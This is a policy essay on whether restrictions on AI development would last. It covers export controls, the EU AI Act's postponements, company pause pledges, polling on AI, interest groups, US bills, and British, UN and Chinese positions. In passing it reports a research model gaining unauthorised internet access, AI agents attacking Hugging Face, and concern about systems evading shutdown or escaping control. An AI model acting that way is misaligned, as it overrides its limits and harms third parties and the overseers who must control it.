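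Chip export rules have been unstable for a different reason, which is that a lot of money depends on them. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. Two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was scrapping the rule. In April 2025 it blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier limits, and in July it reversed that decision. That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

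The export controls that began in October 2022 still exist. They survived a change of party in the White House, unlike Biden's order, and have support among both Republicans and Democrats who worry about China. But their contents have changed repeatedly. If officials raise the limit on what companies may sell while keeping the restraint's name, measuring success by how many years it lasts would be misleading. Officials could easily weaken a compute threshold in the same way.

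The European Union's AI Act is an ordinary law, so no single leader can revoke it. Its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to choose employees or decide who gets a loan, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. Technical standards were late, and companies had complained that the rules would hold Europe back.

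Legislators delayed the duties by 16 months for one group and a year for the other but did not repeal them, and there were practical reasons for the delay. But the duties they postponed would have been expensive for companies, and they left in place the Act's existing bans on practices such as social scoring, which few European companies wanted to engage in. Much as with cloning and landmines, a ban is easy to keep when nobody nearby needs what it prohibits, so its durability isn't really tested until complying becomes a burden.

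### Company promises and OpenAI's two pauses

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind lasted about two and a half years. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to stop regardless of what others did. It argued that stopping alone would not make anyone safer if less careful competitors carried on. It kept a narrower promise to consider a delay if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might relax some of its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

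The companies' reasoning is defensible, and Alexander and others make the same argument against stopping alone. But a promise to pause is meant to bind a company when stopping would hurt it, which is almost always when competitors are close behind. A promise that lapses then will hardly ever apply. It also makes other companies' promises less reliable, because each company now has a reason to expect the others to carry on.

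OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. By November the company reported that frontier training had no live internet access and that a central system could cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

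These pauses are evidence that a leading company can interrupt its most valuable work without collapsing, which many people doubted in 2023. Like the recombinant DNA moratorium, they addressed a specific fault and ended once there was a remedy. But the second pause lasted only eleven days, too short for a competitor to gain much ground, and OpenAI alone decided when to begin, what to include and whether the remedy was good enough. Nobody has yet seen what OpenAI or any other leading company would do if it found a fault that took a year to fix and a rival released a stronger model in the third month.

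## Who supports restriction, and how firm that support is

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and large majorities tell pollsters they would accept slower progress in return for safety. But very few rank AI among the issues they care about most. Restrictions lasting years would need supporters who kept backing them even when that meant giving something up, so the strength of people's feelings matters as much as the size of the majority.

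### What Americans think of AI's pace

AP-NORC, a joint polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans.

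Quinnipiac University asked a more alarming question the same month: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The sample was 1,202 people, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*. The combined 73% may include people who put the chance of extinction at only 1%, since they could honestly answer "somewhat concerned".

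In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about AI agents doing harm on their own. Supporters of a halt mostly emphasise agents that escape control, which is the less common worry among the public.

Question wording affects all such results, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five 2026 surveys that asked about AI in different ways. More people were negative than positive in every one. Roser used only surveys that recruited people at random, because polls of online volunteers can be badly wrong. One volunteer poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew Research Center found 3% when it asked a random sample the same question.

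Polls on data centres show how much the answers offered can affect the result. In March, Quinnipiac found that 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey at about the same time found only 49% opposed, but it let people say they were neutral, and 30% did.

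### Polls on a pause

Several pollsters have asked about stopping development, though none of the questions below describes a permanent ban or a halt lasting decades.

| Pollster | Date and sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | July–August 2025, 1,509 adults | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% for, 16% against |
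| Future of Life Institute | Published October 2025, US adults | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds for |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026, 1,202 adults | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

In *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, Verasight told respondents that "some experts" had proposed the pause, which may have made it sound more respectable. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which ran the other survey, campaigns for the policy. Even so, the two surveys had similar results.

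Support for stopping AI was less than half as high in the Quinnipiac poll, which also offered a slowdown as an option. The polls differ in date and wording, so the extra option may not explain the whole gap. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also concluded, from its own September poll, that Americans want to slow AI and not stop it. A politician who proposed a slowdown could appeal to the 77% who chose either slowing or stopping. One who proposed an open-ended halt could count on only the 30% who chose stopping, and would have to persuade many of the others that a slowdown was not enough.

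### A steady level of worry

Pew has asked the same basic question about AI in daily life since 2021. The Pew Research Center figures are percentages of American adults.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
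| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Concern jumped after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and has hardly moved since, although the models have improved enormously. The latest survey ended in June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but Quinnipiac polled both before and after the attack. In March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 53% in September. This counts against the hope that one frightening incident will transform opinion. It also suggests that today's worry does not depend on a recent scare and could last after news coverage fades.

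Other measures have moved more. Concern about AI's effect on the environment rose from 41% to 53% in a year, according to a poll that Cappelletti cites, and Democrats drove much of the increase. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* found in September that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. A widening gap between the parties would be a bad sign for any long-term restriction, because support would then depend on who was in office. The gap is still modest on the broader question of whether people are more concerned than excited about AI. Roser notes that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans told Pew they were more concerned.

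Using AI does not seem to reduce people's fears about it. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that people in rich countries with many daily AI users tend to fear more for the future, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". A worldwide halt would also need support in countries where people are less worried.

### Few people put AI first

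The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two.

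A Fox News poll from the same spring seems to contradict this. In that poll, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). People can easily say that when a pollster asks about AI alone, because they don't have to put it ahead of prices, health care or a war.

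If a quarter of that 2% switched parties over AI, the winning margin would change by one percentage point, enough to decide a very close race but not to change the result in most districts. Those voters would also need a party to switch to. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

Jain thinks opinion could change quickly once people feel the effects, and compares AI to abortion. Polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022 did not show how much the decision would hurt Republicans. That decision took away a right people already had. An AI disaster might change opinion in a similar way, but judging by the Quinnipiac figures, it would probably have to affect far more people than the Hugging Face attack did.

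### When the question mentions a cost

Most respondents still favour caution when pollsters say it might slow progress. In a Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. In September, 81% told Quinnipiac that safety mattered more than staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14% put innovation first, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

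Mentioning China does little to reduce support for restriction. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about 80% of voters preferred a careful approach, while 20% preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In April 2026, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that most voters wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

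These questions describe the downsides of restriction mildly. "More slowly" does not specify how much slower, and saying that a country might fall behind leaves open the possibility that it stays ahead. Polls on climate policy have often found that a majority would pay $1 a month, but that the majority disappears when the price rises to $10. The AI polls also used forced-choice questions rather than experiments. A better test would ask a random half of the sample about a ten-year halt, and ask the other half the same question after telling them that the halt would cut their retirement savings by a tenth or give China a two-year lead. The difference between the two groups would show how much support falls when people are told about a specific downside.

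A president who wanted to end a halt could claim that China was pulling ahead, and many voters would find it easy to believe. In June, 43% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. Asked which country was more advanced, three times as many named China as named the United States, though many were unsure.

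### How support could fade

The economist Anthony Downs described a common pattern in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). The public discovers a problem with alarm and demands action, then gradually learns what people would have to give up to solve it and loses interest, often before anyone has solved it.

A successful halt on AI could speed up this process. Developers would stop producing more dangerous models, so people would see fewer new incidents that reminded them why the halt existed, while patients and investors would still notice what they had lost. Similarly, after governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing the year 2000 computer bug, very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. People who turned 18 ten years into the halt would also have been only eight when it began.

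The nuclear freeze campaign shows that broad support for a policy can fail to decide an election. In the early 1980s around 70% of Americans told pollsters they wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons. Voters approved a freeze in eight of the nine states that held referendums on it in November 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution the next year. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states. The campaign shrank, though it had probably helped push him towards the negotiations that abolished a class of missiles in 1987. Sanders now cites those negotiations as a model for a deal with China.

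Voter indifference can also protect a law. Once Congress had passed a permanent ban and funded an agency to enforce it, opponents would need to win votes to repeal it, and most voters might not care enough to help them. A pause that needed renewing every two years would lack this protection. But lobbyists have the most influence on issues that voters ignore, and the lobbyists against a halt would have a great deal of money.

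### Workers, churches and populists

The campaign for restriction includes people who want quite different things. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could imagine self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway all day and night (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A ban on superintelligence would not stop those trucks, and a law requiring a human driver, which would protect his job, would not restrict superintelligence.

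About 80% of adults in that poll wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers, and about the same share wanted it to keep AI under human control. Annenberg found that 41% of employed people were worried about losing their jobs or hours to AI. But in The Argument's poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, with software engineering and manufacturing the exceptions. They also said they would support a jobs guarantee or a basic income if AI caused widespread harm. A government could therefore win over many worried workers with such policies while frontier development continued.

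Religious groups may be steadier supporters of restriction, because an objection based on human dignity does not weaken when a company fixes a security flaw or publishes good safety test results. Pope Leo XIV has said he chose his name partly because of AI, after Leo XIII, who defended workers during the industrial revolution. But most religious leaders have asked for AI that serves people, and many could accept well-regulated general AI.

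Populists on both the left and right distrust large technology companies. Sanders and Steve Bannon have both campaigned against data centres, and in September they attended the same conference on AI. Axios describes this as a political realignment that doesn't follow the usual left-right division. Local opponents of data centres complain mainly about electricity bills, water and noise. A company could satisfy some of them by paying for its own power station or building somewhere else, and still train the same model.

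Safety campaigners are the most committed to a halt for its own sake, and they would still care about it after ten quiet years. But they depend on the other groups for numbers, and a halt that relied on workers' fear of unemployment could lose much of its support if governments dealt with that problem separately.

### Investors, AI companies and the midterms

Investors have the clearest reason to oppose a halt. About 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and a record third of American wealth is in the same shares, according to Axios. If a halt cut the value of those shares by 30%, the whole market would fall by about 12%, even if no other share moved. Many of the people losing money would be ordinary people with pensions, who might tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and still be furious if a halt shrank their savings.

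This pressure would probably be greatest before and just after a halt began. Once investors had taken their losses, they would have less to protect, and some would have moved their money elsewhere. A company that already had one of the best permitted models might come to like a rule that kept better ones off the market. But anyone who expected the halt to end could still make a lot of money by buying chips early and lobbying for a restart.

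AI companies disagree about regulation, and a company's public requests and its executives' political donations can support different policies. The Star reported in March that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put tens of millions of dollars into electing politicians friendly to AI and lobbying for light regulation. Andreessen's firm and Brockman were early backers of Leading the Future, a political group that began in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports AI safety rules. Brockman has since joined Sam Altman in proposing shared limits on AI's capabilities, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to word the employees' petition on pacing.

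Candidates in the November 2026 midterms had good reason to criticise AI. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March found that 57% thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite, according to The Washington Times (2026). Data centres became an issue in several major races. Two days after the vote, Michael Kleinman, head of US policy at the Future of Life Institute, responded to the Senate results with a statement titled "The pro-human movement is winning".

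That title reflects a campaigner's view of the results. A candidate who criticises AI and wins may have won because of the economy, the Iran war or an unpopular opponent. To find AI's effect, researchers would need to compare similar races in which only one candidate took a clear position, or ask voters which issue changed their minds. Only 6% of respondents named AI among their top two issues a few months before the election, so AI is unlikely to have decided many seats.

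### The bills in Congress

The Sanders–Casar bill goes much further than most voters have asked Congress to go. Besides the permanent ban and the pause, it would create a cabinet-level agency that could supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Sanders and Casar compare the bill's penalty of up to 20 years in prison to existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

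The ban would cover systems that match humans across a broad range of tasks, systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and systems that someone could "easily" modify to match humans. The last provision would stop a company from escaping the ban by leaving out one component, but nobody could know exactly which models were legal until the agency or a court decided. Companies that might accept a ban on a distant superintelligence would fight one that could cover a product they release next year.

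Some of the people building these products support the bill. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks the present course will most likely end in catastrophe. Their support makes it harder to dismiss the bill as the work of people who don't understand the technology, but the bill still needs Republican votes.

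Three milder proposals come closer to what the 47% in Quinnipiac's poll want. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test frontier models and block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
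- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with an explicit limit on speed, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. A regulator inside the Commerce Department would also answer to the president, so one president could use the power to block almost every large model and the next could appoint an official who never used it. The agency in the Sanders–Casar bill would have the same weakness, although the bill's permanent ban would remain in the law.

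Any bill that has not passed by the time a new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027 will expire. Supporters would then have to reintroduce it and find a new sponsor if the previous one has left Congress.

### Which measures have legal force

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Before Congress | None unless it passes |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Proposed or in draft | None unless they pass |
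| White House accord | Signed on 29 September | Voluntary |
| US export controls | In force | Binding, but officials can change them |
| Sobel's British bill | Before Parliament | None unless it passes |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for 2027 | None yet |
| Declaration by 22 countries | Adopted on 21 September | Political only |

The White House accord is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could make it harder for a company to hide a serious problem, but a voluntary accord cannot force the company to stop training when the auditor finds one. Companies have also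 weakened earlier promises when competitors were close behind.

The administration has acted more forcefully under powers it already had. Axios describes it as taking on "an unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper" after Anthropic revealed in April that its Mythos model could find and exploit hidden security flaws. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare. They were back on 1 July. Congress had never voted on this binding restriction on a leading company, and officials could impose or lift another just as quickly.

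States have also begun to act. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order in September to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced his own plan days later. Cappelletti describes both as possible presidential candidates for 2028. If AI becomes a major issue in that campaign, competition between them could keep it in the news for two more years. State laws can stay in force when the president changes, but states can't negotiate a halt with China.

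### Britain and the United Nations

Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, links the British and American bills to the fear that powerful systems will escape human control. The British government shares some of that fear but does not accept the ban. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and called on nations to agree that people must always keep control. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

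Those aims are compatible with almost any speed of development. A company could report incidents, admit independent inspectors and still train the largest model it could afford. Burnham also wants international principles before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. That order gives the government a reason to delay domestic law until other countries agree, and the G20 includes the United States and China.

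At the United Nations in September, governments used much stronger language than they were willing to put into law. An independent scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls, and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council alongside Altman and Amodei. The declaration that 22 countries adopted that week has no penalties. The Security Council can impose binding obligations, but the United States and China can each veto them, and Trump had just rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

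### China's position

China's government has said for several years that people should control AI, including in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, with headquarters in Shanghai.

None of these statements calls for a halt, and Beijing also wants AI adopted quickly. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government with those targets might accept limits on a dangerous superintelligence while strongly resisting limits on ordinary frontier models. It might also support a world organisation mainly to gain influence over the rules.

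Trump and Xi's meetings in the autumn produced much less than campaigners had hoped. Before their talks at the White House in late September, Cappelletti reported that AI safety would probably be a central subject. When they met with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen in November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but did not agree to limit AI. Talks can lead to an agreement, as they did for Reagan and Gorbachev, but neither the United States nor China has publicly committed to slowing AI development.

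### Forecasts of adoption

Politicians and forecasters give restriction poor odds. About 2% of the bills introduced in a typical recent Congress become law, and the Sanders–Casar bill probably has a lower chance because it would impose large costs and its sponsors are in the minority. The public also seems to expect restriction to fail. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, most people thought that companies would eventually build superhuman AI, even though nearly two-thirds wanted a pause. This pessimism could discourage people from campaigning, but it could also fade quickly if the United States and China began serious negotiations.

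Kokotajlo gives a 5–20% chance that governments adopt an international deal something like Plan A, and his team estimates a roughly 48% chance that such a deal would seriously fail within ten years. Together, these estimates imply only about a 3–10% chance that governments will adopt such a deal and keep it from seriously failing for a decade.
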